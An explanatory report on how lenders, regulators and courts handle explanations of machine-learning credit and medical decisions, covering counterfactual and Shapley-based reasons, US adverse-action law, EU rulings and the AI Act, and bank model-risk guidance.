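Wachter and colleagues show how much the choice of distance measure matters, using a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. With a crude measure, the search proposed impossible records, including one with a grade average of −1.6. With the scaled measure, it left the earlier grades unchanged and moved the exam scores by plausible amounts. For both black students among the five examples, the nearest counterfactual also changed their race to white. Nobody can act on that change, but it showed that the model depended on race.

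The method assumes that inputs can change one at a time. In another example, a woman learns that her diabetes risk score would be 0.51 if her insulin level were 154.3. The statement is true of the model, but a drug that brought her insulin to that level might not lower her actual risk. Wachter and colleagues accept this limit, partly because accurate causal models are hard to build, and partly because people can also use counterfactuals to spot errors in their records. This defence is reasonable for error-checking but weak for medical advice.

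Several counterfactuals can be true at once. If the lender in the earlier example refuses anyone with a risk above 0.30, the applicant would have passed with either the first group's debts (a risk of 0.25) or the second group's income (0.15). The search can stop at a counterfactual that isn't the nearest, so Wachter and colleagues run it from several random starting points and keep the best result. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes five types of counterfactual and finds that computing them exactly is generally intractable, except in restricted settings such as models with only yes-or-no inputs.

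### From shares to the reasons in a notice

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US federal regulator, publishes an official commentary on the rule that entitles refused applicants to reasons. In *Comment for 1002.9*, the CFPB doesn't fix the number of reasons but considers more than four unlikely to help. Lenders can choose the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of either people who only just passed or all applicants. They can also use other methods that give substantially similar results.

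Each factor on a scorecard has its own points, so the reasons for a refusal can be found by subtraction. A black box has no separate points, so Nair and colleagues use Shapley shares instead. They choose an acceptable record for comparison, run the model on every mixture of that record and the refused applicant's, and rank the factors by their shares. They work in log odds, the scale on which such models usually add up evidence, rather than probabilities. They write that applicants are commonly compared with a record close to the best possible, but they find a more typical record easier to justify.

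Nair and colleagues demonstrate their method on simulated credit card customers and a neural network with ten inputs. One refused applicant has a predicted risk of 0.858, against a cut-off of 0.25. The largest shares of the gap come from accounts 30 days late (31%), the amount past due (29%), the age of the applicant's credit history (27%) and accounts 60 days late (17%). A lender that listed all four would in effect be giving late payment as a reason three times. Nair and colleagues therefore merge the ten inputs into five groups and recalculate the shares. Late payment now accounts for 76% and credit age for 30%, while the other groups are zero or slightly negative, so two reasons are enough. Merging also prevents some impossible combinations of input values and cuts the number of model runs from 1,024 to 32.

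The choice of reference group can affect an explanation more than errors in the model do. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulated credit files for which they knew the true risk formula. They compared each refused applicant with 50 people who had narrowly passed. When they replaced the fitted model with the true formula, the leading reason for refusal changed for 7% of applicants. It changed for 32% when they used the 50 people most similar to the applicant instead of a random 50.

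In the starkest case, the applicant had recently fallen seriously behind on an account and was using 53% of a $30,809 credit limit. The random comparison group also used 53% of its credit on average, but only about half its members had any late account, so late payment was the leading reason. Everyone in the more similar group had a late account, but they used only 27% of their credit on average, so credit use became the leading reason when the applicant was compared with them.

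Sudjianto and Burakov leave the choice between the groups open, but it probably depends on what the applicant needs. If the late account on the file belongs to someone else, the broad comparison is much more likely to reveal the mistake, because comparing applicants with people who share a problem hides it. The narrow comparison is more useful to someone whose record is accurate, since they can pay down a balance but can't undo a missed payment. The CFPB's commentary forbids lenders to leave out a principal reason, but which reasons are principal depends on the comparison.

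The lender still has to put the result into words. The CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* contains a sample form with ready-made phrases. In the two-input example, the first reference group would lead to "Excessive obligations in relation to income" and the second to "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested". Merged inputs make this step harder because a large share for "use of credit" doesn't show whether the balance was too high or the limit too low, and the applicant would need to know which.

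The commentary also lets lenders name a factor, such as "length of residence", without explaining how it counted against the applicant. This can mislead applicants when it isn't obvious which direction is bad. In Sudjianto and Burakov's case, the second-largest reason under the random comparison was the age of the credit file, which went back more than 24 years. They had built their simulation so that an older file meant a higher risk for heavy users of credit. An applicant who read "length of credit history" in a notice would naturally assume that the history was too short.

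*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) warns that explanations highlighting a few inputs give decision-makers unchecked power. The lender chooses the comparison, the groups and the phrases, and the applicant sees only the phrases.

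## Who has a legal right to an explanation?

In the United States, people who are refused credit have had a legal right to the reasons since the 1970s, long before lenders used machine learning. Europeans have a right to information about how an automated system reached a decision about them, and judges have only recently clarified what that right includes. Patients have no equivalent right in either place and rely mainly on consent and liability law.

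### The American lender's duty

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits discrimination in lending, partly by requiring lenders to explain refusals. Under the U.S. Code (2021), a lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must either send specific reasons in writing or tell the applicant how to get them. In the second case, the applicant has 60 days to request the reasons, and the lender has 30 days to provide them.

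Regulation B, the CFPB's rule implementing the Act, also requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors that the lender "actually considered or scored". This comes close to making faithfulness a legal requirement.

An appendix to the regulation shows how precise the wording has to be. Some lenders consider references from banks but ignore those from finance companies. The CFPB requires these lenders to write "insufficient bank references" instead of "insufficient credit references", the phrase on its own sample form. Otherwise an applicant might collect more references that the lender will ignore.

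The duty also covers existing customers. Closing someone's account or cutting their credit limit counts as adverse action, unless the lender makes the same change to all or nearly all accounts in that class.

A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies when the decision relies on a report from a credit bureau or similar agency. The lender must then disclose any credit score it used and the key factors that lowered it, usually no more than four. It must also name the agency and explain that the agency didn't make the decision. The law also covers landlords, employers and insurers. A list of what lowered the credit score doesn't satisfy ECOA, because the lender may have refused for some other reason.

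PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) points out that when a lender refuses someone after checking their rental history, ECOA entitles them to the reasons however the lender got the record. They also get the Fair Credit Reporting Act's disclosures about reports, but only if the record came from a reporting agency.

### The withdrawn circulars

These rules are harder to follow when a lender uses machine learning, because it may not know why its model refused someone. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (May 2022) states that the duty is the same whatever technology the lender uses, so a lender may not use a model if that leaves it unable to give specific and accurate reasons. A footnote adds that lenders using post-hoc explanations must be able to check their accuracy, since these explanations only approximate the model. The CFPB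 warned that this may be impossible for less interpretable models.

Circular 2023-03, released by the CFPB in September 2023 and later printed in the Federal Register (CFPB, 2024), addresses lenders that give vague reasons for credit decisions. If an algorithm refuses an applicant because of their profession, "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested" would probably not be an adequate reason, even if the lender believed that the profession predicted low earnings. Similarly, a lender that cut a customer's credit limit because of where they shopped could not just write "purchasing history". It would probably have to give details such as the type of shop or the goods. The Federal Trade Commission described a similar practice in 2008, when it alleged that the card company CompuCredit had reduced credit lines partly because customers used pawn shops and night clubs.

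The CFPB also said that specific wording matters more with complex models, because a lender can name a factor in a notice without describing how it affected the decision. When the factor has no obvious connection to repaying a loan, an accurate name may be the only clue the applicant gets.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. Its web page for *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) now contains only the title and a note that the content has moved to an archive. Morgan Lewis, a law firm, still listed both circulars as withdrawn when it last updated its *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* in April 2026.

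The withdrawal left in place the requirements for specific and accurate reasons, which are in the statute, the regulation and its official commentary. Circulars were never binding on lenders, as the CFPB's *About Consumer Financial Protection Circulars* states. In the CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), acting director Russell Vought argued that the agency should issue guidance only if it is necessary and reduces compliance costs. He singled out an opinion about bank fees for criticism but did not argue that either circular had misread the law.

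Lenders and applicants have lost the old circular's detailed guidance. A court would now have to decide whether "income insufficient" is an acceptable reason when the model used the applicant's profession, and it may or may not find that guidance persuasive. Enforcement has weakened too. Vought wrote that the CFPB would limit its enforcement to what statutes require, leaving more to the states and other federal agencies. Applicants can still sue under ECOA, but someone who receives a plausible false reason is unlikely to know that they have a case.

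The worry that lenders will give false reasons is realistic. The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (January 2025) reported on examinations of lenders that used machine learning. According to *CFS Bites of the Month*, a newsletter from the law firm Hudson Cook, examiners found that car lenders had not checked whether their methods of selecting reasons were accurate.

### Discrimination without intent

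In April 2026 the CFPB changed a different part of Regulation B. Since 1977 the regulation had recognised an "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for unintentional discrimination. For example, if a model gave points for years at the same address and approved 60% of applicants from one ethnic group but 40% from another, the lender might have had to show that the factor met a legitimate business need and that no less discriminatory method would have met it equally well.

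The amended regulation, in force since 21 July 2026, states that ECOA contains no such test. Someone who claims discrimination now has to show that the lender intended it. Lenders still can't use a neutral-looking factor as a deliberate stand-in for race or sex, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The Fair Housing Act still allows claims based on effects for mortgages, and some state laws allow them for other loans.

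The amendments to Regulation B leave the duty to give reasons unchanged. In *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that strongly opposes the amendments, lists adverse action notices among the parts that did not change. The CFPB's summary page for the regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*, still includes them.

But notices are a poor substitute for the effects test. In the example, a lender could truthfully tell every refused applicant that they had not lived at their address long enough, and none would learn that this factor excluded one group more often than another. Someone would have to compare many decisions to see that pattern. Bloomberg Government's *CFPB Risks Defanging Fair Lending Enforcement as AI Use Grows* (2025) notes that a statistical analysis of outcomes may be the only way to detect it, because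 lenders guard their algorithms as trade secrets. The comparison will be harder for small-business loans, because another CFPB rule, issued in May 2026, dropped prices and reasons for refusal from the data that lenders must report.

Four organisations sued on 27 May 2026 to overturn the April rule. One of them, SolasAI, sells software for testing models for discrimination. In their *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (National Fair Housing Alliance, 2026), they argue that the rule contradicts the statute and that the CFPB adopted it through an inadequate process, for instance by allowing only 32 days for comments. The CFPB's main argument is that ECOA's wording covers only intentional discrimination. The National Consumer Law Center replies that Congress modelled ECOA on employment law, where the Supreme Court had already accepted the effects test.

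The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case continues. According to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor, the two sides will file arguments until 12 January 2027, an appeal is likely whoever wins, and the Supreme Court may well side with the CFPB.

States can go further than federal law. Colorado's AI act of 2024 would have covered important decisions in several fields, including lending and health care. It would have entitled people who received an unfavourable decision to the principal reasons, an account of the AI's part in the decision, and a chance to correct their data and appeal. Legislators postponed the act to June 2026 and then, in May 2026, before it took effect, replaced it with a narrower law due to start on 1 January 2027. The new law drops many of the duties to manage risk but keeps a duty to explain unfavourable decisions.

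### Europe's right to meaningful information

Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects, whereas ECOA applies to any credit decision, whether a person or a machine makes it. Article 22 bans these automated decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. When the basis is a contract or consent, the person can contest the decision and demand that a human review it. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

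For years it was unclear whether these articles gave people a right to an explanation, because those words appear only in the GDPR's preamble, which isn't binding. Companies could also easily avoid Article 22 by having one company calculate the score and another make the decision. The EU's Court of Justice has now dealt with both problems.

The first case (C-634/21) concerned SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA about the score, and SCHUFA explained in general terms how its scoring worked but kept the weights secret. It argued that it made no decisions, since it only supplied scores to lenders. In December 2023 the Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the duty to explain the score would have fallen only on the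 lender, which would not have had the information to do so.

In the second case (C-203/22), a mobile phone company refused a customer in Austria a contract costing about 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer asked how the assessment worked, and Dun & Bradstreet claimed that the answer was a trade secret.

In February 2025 the Court ruled that Article 15 gives people a right to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because most people could not understand either. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result. This is essentially the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017.

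A company that claims a trade secret must still give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the applicant's and decides how much the applicant may see. The Court also ruled out an Austrian provision that normally denied access if it would reveal a trade secret. Under this procedure, someone independent may compare the explanation with the actual method, an advantage that ECOA does not give applicants. But this check happens only if the applicant complains and is willing to wait, which few people would do over a phone contract.

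### The EU AI Act

The GDPR leaves out decisions in which a person has a real say, as when a loan officer considers a score along with other evidence. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, covers some of them. It classes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but not AI that detects financial fraud. Medical AI is generally high-risk if it is a device that needs an outside body's approval, or a safety component of one.

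Article 13 requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for their users, meaning banks and hospitals rather than applicants and patients, to interpret the output and use it properly. Developers must give these users instructions that cover the system's accuracy and limits and, where applicable, include information that helps to explain its output. Article 14 requires developers to design the system so that people can oversee it. Those people must be able to understand its limits, avoid trusting it too much, and override or stop it.

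Article 86 gives individuals the right to ask whoever used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of its role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision need not be fully automated, but it must affect the person significantly, in a way that they think harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article covers only uses listed in one annex to the Act. Credit scoring is listed, so a refused borrower could invoke Article 86. Software that prioritises emergency patients is also listed, but the usual software for reading scans isn't, so a patient with a suspicious scan generally could not invoke it.

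Articles 13 and 14 were due to apply to credit scoring from 2 August 2026 and to medical devices from 2 August 2027. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and 2 August 2028 for medical devices. Article 86 is not among the provisions named in the delay, but the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk are postponed. A borrower who relied on Article 86 before December 2027 would therefore probably face a dispute over whether it covers anything yet.

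### What patients can demand

A patient's main protection is the rule that doctors need informed consent. In the UK and many US states, doctors must disclose the risks and alternatives that a reasonable patient would consider important. For a biopsy, that clearly includes the chance of bleeding. If AI software is the main reason for suspecting cancer, it might also include the software's rate of false alarms. The case for including how the software processes pixels is much weaker, since doctors don't have to explain how a scanner or a laboratory test works. Some laws go a little further. Texas, for example, requires practitioners to tell patients when they use AI in diagnosis, but doesn't require them to explain it.

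The GDPR gives European patients little more, because a doctor normally makes the decision. The SCHUFA ruling could conceivably change this. If doctors at a hospital almost always followed a risk score, a patient could argue that they "draw strongly" on it and that the score is therefore the real decision. The Court has not yet ruled on such a case.

A patient who is harmed can sue the doctor or hospital for negligence, or the manufacturer for a defective product. Negligence usually depends on whether the doctor acted as a competent doctor would have, and following an unexplained output isn't automatically negligent. A lawsuit can force the defendants to disclose records, but only after the harm has happened, and proving that a black box caused it may require expensive experts.

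A new EU directive on product liability reduces that difficulty. It expressly covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts can order manufacturers to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, provided the patient shows that this is likely. The directive does not require anyone to explain a model, but it makes selling an unexplainable one riskier for manufacturers.

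Treating patients and borrowers differently makes some sense, because a patient can usually question the doctor, get a second opinion and refuse treatment, while a borrower has to accept the lender's decision or go elsewhere. But these options do little to help patients who never learn that software was involved, or whom it wrongly cleared, since they have no reason to ask.

### Is an interpretable model ever compulsory?

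None of these laws requires an interpretable model. ECOA comes closest in practice, because a lender that can't identify its real reasons can't lawfully refuse anyone credit. A scorecard makes those reasons easy to identify, but a lender using a neural network can also comply if its attribution method picks out the right factors.

Article 13 of the AI Act requires that banks and hospitals be able to interpret a system's output, which they can do without following the calculation. A radiologist, for example, can interpret a score of 0.8 by knowing how often that score turns out to mean cancer. The article could be read more strictly, but it doesn't rule out any type of model, and regulators and courts still have to decide how much transparency is enough.

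Using an interpretable model doesn't always satisfy the legal duty to explain. After the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, a company could publish every weight in a logistic regression and still fail to explain the result if the applicant couldn't make sense of the numbers. But a correct counterfactual from a black-box model might be enough.

The main weakness of these legal rights is the lack of proof. An American lender must give accurate reasons, but it doesn't have to send the applicant evidence that they are accurate. It also doesn't have to disclose which comparison group it used, though that choice can change the main reason it gives.

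## How far have banks and other lenders adopted explainable AI?

The most detailed evidence on lenders' use of explainable AI comes from large US banks. They usually limit the complexity of their credit models, then use SHAP or a similar method to find the reasons for each refusal. American lenders don't have to prove that the reasons they give are accurate, so applicants depend on how carefully each lender works them out. For smaller lenders and other countries, the main evidence is surveys of how many firms use AI and what their executives think about it.

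### What the surveys found

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) presents a survey of firms across the industry that the Bank conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority. Of the 118 firms that took part, 75% already used AI and another 10% planned to within three years, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*. Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI* puts the 2022 share of firms using AI at 58%. Outside suppliers provided a third of AI applications, up from 17% in 2022, which helps explain why about half of the firms using AI only partly understood it. The regulators run the survey every two years, as Latham & Watkins' *The AI Revolution* notes, so the 2024 figures are now mainly useful as a baseline.

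*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) presents a broader survey, with funding from the British government. The 628 respondents, from 151 jurisdictions, are 352 financial firms, 146 AI suppliers and 130 central banks and other regulators. Of the firms, 81% are adopting AI to some degree, and 54% are at least piloting it for modelling credit risk. Among the regulators, 56% count opaque models and a lack of explainability among the top risks, compared with 80% for data privacy and 70% for unreliable outputs.

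The Cambridge survey also found disagreement about who should be responsible for AI. Regulators most often place the main responsibility on the financial firm (38%), but only 18% of firms agree, and 35% prefer to decide case by case. A bank that expects to share the blame with its supplier could have less reason to insist on an explanation of how the AI it buys works.

The third survey asked 300 banking leaders in 31 countries whether they would use a black box if it offered better performance, returns or liquidity than an explainable model. *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 63% said they would. The research firm FT Longitude produced the survey with SAS and Microsoft, which both sell AI products to banks.

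The question behind the 63% figure was about willingness rather than practice, and it assumed that the black box had an advantage, so the figure doesn't show that most banks would refuse people mortgages without knowing why. The question also mentioned liquidity, so some respondents may have been thinking of how a bank manages its own cash, where no customer needs an explanation. The answers about current practice are more worrying. Of these banks, 26% have no dedicated policy on the risks of AI models, and 92% have at least one large language model that someone developed or runs outside the bank's formal controls. But the survey's sponsors have a commercial interest in such findings, because banks with weak controls are potential customers.

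The surveys also differ on how common AI is in credit decisions. In the FT Longitude survey, 299 of the 300 banks use it in credit and risk decisions, compared with 54% in the Cambridge survey. The Cambridge figure covers only one use, and the survey's sample includes many financial technology firms that may not lend. Neither figure measures how many lenders can explain why they refused someone credit.

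### How large banks limit their models

FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026) describes lenders' practices in much more detail. FinRegLab, a nonprofit research group, drew on discussions with banks in a working group convened by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The framework mainly reflects large banks that build their own models. These banks described their own work, so the framework is better evidence of which methods they use than of how well they use them.

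Logistic regression is still common in lending. Developers of these models usually choose a small set of inputs that overlap as little as possible. They may also build separate scorecards for different kinds of borrower, but rarely as many as a dozen. Machine learning can search through hundreds of such variations automatically. For example, it can learn that a recent late payment is a weaker warning sign on a card the customer hardly uses than on one they use often. Banks adopted machine learning for fraud detection before they adopted it for lending, partly because of the regulations on credit decisions.

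Banks have two ways to keep a machine-learning model explainable, and most combine them. One is to restrict the model before training it. Developers can limit the number of splits in each decision tree, layers in a neural network, or inputs to each of the network's hidden units. They can also give the model fewer inputs overall. According to FinRegLab, banks tend to prefer simpler models, while other lenders may be more willing to use thousands of inputs.

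A common restriction allows a model's predicted risk to move in only one direction as an input rises. Suppose that 6% of customers who barely use their credit cards default, compared with 3% of those who use a moderate share of their limits and 12% of those close to their limits. An unrestricted model can learn this U-shaped pattern. If the developers require that predicted risk never fall as card use rises, the model can't rate the first group as riskier than the second. If those two groups are equally large, the best fit is 4.5% for both, which underestimates the risk for light users and overestimates it for moderate ones.

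In return, the bank gets a simpler explanation. Under the restricted model, using less credit can never raise the predicted risk, so "credit usage too high" always points in the right direction. Under the unrestricted model, that reason would be false for a customer whose usage was too low, so a bank that keeps the U shape needs a separate reason for each case and a reliable way to send each customer the right one. FinRegLab reports that some lenders avoid such patterns altogether to simplify their notices.

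The second way is to use a more complex model and analyse it afterwards. Many lenders now use SHAP for this, often in a version designed for decision trees. For neural networks, they tend to use integrated gradients, a related method that suits models whose output changes smoothly. Some companies used to train a second, simpler model to imitate the first and then explain the imitation. FinRegLab writes that lenders should not use this method for adverse action notices, because it can't accurately measure how much each input mattered in the original model.

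Banks also keep their credit models fixed between updates, so the models don't learn from each new applicant. To update a model, developers train a new version on new data, and the bank checks it before use. The objection that software, unlike aspirin, changes as it takes in new data is therefore weaker for bank lending, although a fixed model can still go out of date.

FinRegLab adds that banks don't widely use generative AI to make credit decisions, because they doubt they can manage the risks. That seems to conflict with the FT Longitude survey, in which 82% of banking leaders said their organisations used generative AI for decision-making. Both findings may be right if most of those decisions aren't about whether to approve a loan.

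Important choices behind simpler models can be hard to see too. FinRegLab describes a developer with four overlapping measures of an applicant's highest credit limit. The first includes cards on which the applicant is only an authorised user, the second leaves those out, the third covers store cards and the fourth covers most kinds of revolving credit. The developer might put the second and third into a logistic regression without knowing what distinct risk each captures. Banks usually keep thorough records of the inputs they include, but not of those they leave out. Selbst and Barocas recommend that developers also record the alternatives they rejected.

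### Explanations for validators

Bank validators use explanations to look for relationships that make no business sense. Alongside SHAP, they often use partial dependence plots, which show how a model's average prediction changes as one input changes. If a plot showed predicted risk rising with income, a validator would ask whether the pattern was real or came from a fault in the data. The developers might then remove the input or restrict its effect.

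Validators also ask whether a model's complexity is worthwhile. Some banks require developers to build a more traditional model for comparison, and they generally approve the complex one only if it predicts better. Each bank decides how large the improvement has to be.

A few banks put the choice of explanation method through model risk management as well, so somebody has to justify and document it. Others test methods without a formal process. Some have built automated systems to check whether explanations are accurate, in response to earlier government guidance on adverse action notices. The CFPB's withdrawn circulars may therefore still influence lenders that had already built such systems.

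After a model goes into use, some banks keep analysing the reasons they give customers for refusals, because a change in those reasons can alert staff to a problem. If late payments suddenly became the main reason for 35% of refusals instead of 20%, and the model hadn't changed, the bank's applicants or the economy probably had.

### Reasons for customers

To work out which reasons to list in a notice, many lenders compare the applicant with approved applicants. Others compare the applicant with everyone who applied, or measure how far the applicant fell short of the best possible score. Sudjianto and Burakov showed that the choice of comparison group can change the main reason.

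Many lenders also merge related inputs, as Nair and colleagues did. In FinRegLab's example, an applicant's four largest shares all come from late card payments, over different periods and on different kinds of card. When the lender adds related shares together, late payments count for 0.7, heavy use of available credit for 0.2, and large unsecured balances and a recent bankruptcy for 0.1 each, so all four problems fit on the notice.

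The framework also describes a way to test these reasons. The lender replaces all four late-payment figures in the refused applicant's record with those of a well-qualified applicant who has no late payments, then runs the model again. If late payments were a main reason for the refusal, the predicted risk should fall and late payments should drop down the list of reasons. In the example, they disappear from it. The lender repeats this for each reason and for many applicants. It can also change inputs that are not on the list. If changing one of those improves the score more than changing a listed reason does, the ranking is probably wrong.

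This is a much better check than asking whether a reason sounds plausible, because it tests the reason against the model that made the decision. But it isn't conclusive. FinRegLab acknowledges that a risk can be spread over related inputs that the lender has not grouped together. The altered record can also be unusual. In the example, the applicant now has no late payments but has still gone bankrupt and used 101% of their available credit. The training data may have included few such people, which would make the model's score less reliable.

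Even an accurate reason can mislead if it is poorly worded. A notice that mentions late mortgage payments lets someone who never missed one spot the error. But it might lead someone else to prioritize the mortgage over other debts, even though missing payments on those would hurt their score just as much. Some lenders therefore write "recent delinquencies on credit accounts" instead. Others replace "high credit utilization" with a sentence telling customers they are using too much of their available credit. Lenders rarely test the wording on customers, so they have little evidence about which version people understand.

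### Commercial tools and smaller lenders

Lenders can buy explanation software instead of developing their own. FinRegLab worked with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford's business school to test tools from several suppliers on credit models. The researchers changed the inputs that a tool had identified as important and measured how far and in which direction the applicant's score moved. Some tools reliably found the inputs that mattered for individual applicants, but others did not. Many of the tools based on SHAP did well. A bank therefore has to test a tool on its own model rather than assume that it works because it produces a list of reasons.

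The CFPB's 2024 orders against Apple and Goldman Sachs over the Apple Card concerned the mishandling of customers' disputes over transactions and misleading statements about interest-free payments. Sellers of explanation software sometimes cite the case as a warning, wrongly claiming that the companies were fined over credit decisions they couldn't explain. Some customers did complain in 2019 that the card gave women lower credit limits than men, but New York's financial regulator investigated and reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination.

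Smaller banks often lack the staff to build or test a machine-learning model. FinRegLab reports that uncertainty about the technology and about what regulators expect has held back adoption, especially among small and mid-sized banks. Many of them rely on suppliers. Some suppliers provide detailed reports on the model's inputs, structure and test results, while others withhold most of this to protect their intellectual property. The bank remains legally responsible either way. FinRegLab suggests that, before buying, a bank ask the supplier how it tested its method of generating reasons and what the results were.

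A more cautious option is to use machine learning only to reassess applicants whom the bank's traditional model has refused. The new model can then overturn refusals but can't add new ones.

### New American guidance

From April 2011, US banks managed their models under guidance known as SR 11-7, which called for independent experts to challenge each important model and for closer scrutiny of complex ones. The practices in FinRegLab's framework developed under this guidance. On 17 April 2026, eight days after the framework was published, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2 (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026).

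SR 26-2 keeps the principle of independent challenge but sets few requirements for explaining models. Validators are supposed to assess whether a model's design is sound. The agencies suggest that this may mean examining the underlying theory for some models, while for others it may be more practical to use "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models". Under this guidance alone, a bank could approve a black box by comparing its results with another model's, without ever analysing what drives its predictions.

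In consumer lending, the duty to give applicants reasons would still force the bank to do some of that analysis. The bank has no such duty for a model that manages its own cash, so it can largely decide for itself whether to explain the model. This suggests that the law on refusals does more to promote explanation in American banking than the guidance on model risk does.

The new guidance is weaker in other ways. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They say that it contains no enforceable standards and that they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads a bank to break the law or operate unsafely.

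A footnote in the guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. The guidance covers an ensemble of decision trees that scores loan applicants, but not a language model that summarises their applications for a loan officer. Banks therefore have to use their general risk policies to decide how to control the models that people find hardest to understand.

The American Bankers Association thinks this makes room for responsible innovation, according to *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker. The article agrees that the old rules suited predictable statistical models and were slowing the careful use of language models. But it warns against removing a framework without replacing it, because examiners will still question banks about these systems. It adds that the Government Accountability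 Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had concluded that SR 11-7 counted as a rule under the Congressional Review Act, a category that can include non-binding guidance. The article says supervisors expected banks to follow SR 11-7 whatever its label. Banks may therefore doubt that its successor is as optional as it looks.

The three agencies planned to ask banks and others for information about managing the risks of AI models, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*. The OCC was also reviewing its rules so that all the banks it supervises could use new technology. In *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), the law firm Goodwin advised banks to strengthen their controls without waiting for the outcome.

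### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for the examiners who inspect banks. The agency follows a recent presidential order in using "super intelligence" to mean what most people call artificial intelligence, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The framework covers credit decisions along with payments, fraud detection and customer service.

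Explainability is one of nine factors a bank might consider when it rates the risk of a particular use. The others include how serious the decision is, whether the bank can reverse it, how it affects customers and how much the system does without human approval. The OCC also acknowledges that opacity can make it harder for a bank to explain an outcome or notice that it is breaking the law. But it doesn't specify how explainable a credit model has to be.

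The main principle is that examiners should focus more on what happens if an AI fails than on how sophisticated it is. Schroeder (2026), in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, gives the OCC's example that a simple agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model for internal use. By this principle, a plain scorecard that refuses thousands of people could deserve more scrutiny than a neural network that sorts the bank's internal documents. That seems right, since an error in the scorecard would do more harm. However, the principle doesn't settle how examiners should treat two models whose failures would be equally serious but which differ in how easy they are to understand.

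The framework creates no obligations. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC doesn't expect banks to use it to assess themselves. But Schroeder notes that banks typically follow such guidance closely. They know examiners will be reading the framework, so its list of factors may influence banks' behaviour even without legal force.

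Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, thinks this isn't enough. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), the group objects that AI models can reject creditworthy people without a clear reason, and that the framework leaves banks to decide for themselves how AI affects fair lending. Evan LeFlore, one of its directors, asked how a bank could call its processes credible if it couldn't explain a refusal. Phillip Basil, another director, said the framework neglects the final responsibility of boards and senior managers and is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk.

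Basil's points have some basis in the OCC's wording. Morrison Foerster's summary states that banks need not define a separate appetite for AI risk, but also suggests that their boards may do so. These statements don't strictly contradict each other, but a bank could reasonably wonder which the examiner prefers. The framework mentions boards, senior managers and accountable executives, but it describes what they may do rather than what they must do.

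Better Markets also wants a guaranteed explanation for every unfavourable credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models. Federal law already entitles refused applicants to specific reasons, so the first proposal would add little unless it set a stricter standard for those reasons. Audits would add more, because an outside auditor could run the substitution test on a bank's real refusals and check whether its notices list the inputs that mattered, which applicants cannot do themselves.

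The OCC could set a minimum standard for credit refusals alone, letting banks choose their own explanation methods but requiring evidence that the printed reasons are accurate. The arguments for flexibility don't rule this out. The best of them is that banks use AI for very different purposes, so a rule detailed enough for credit scoring would suit a customer-service chatbot poorly. Detailed rules could also favour large banks that can afford specialist staff, and could tie banks to today's explanation methods when better ones may soon appear.

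### Canada and the United Kingdom

Canada's banking supervisor has issued a broader guideline on model risk, E-23, which is due to take effect on 1 May 2027 and covers all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers. Its definition of a model includes AI and machine learning and, unlike the American guidance, does not exclude generative systems. A Canadian bank that used a language model to help assess borrowers would therefore have to manage it under the same guideline as a scorecard, with controls that matched the risk.

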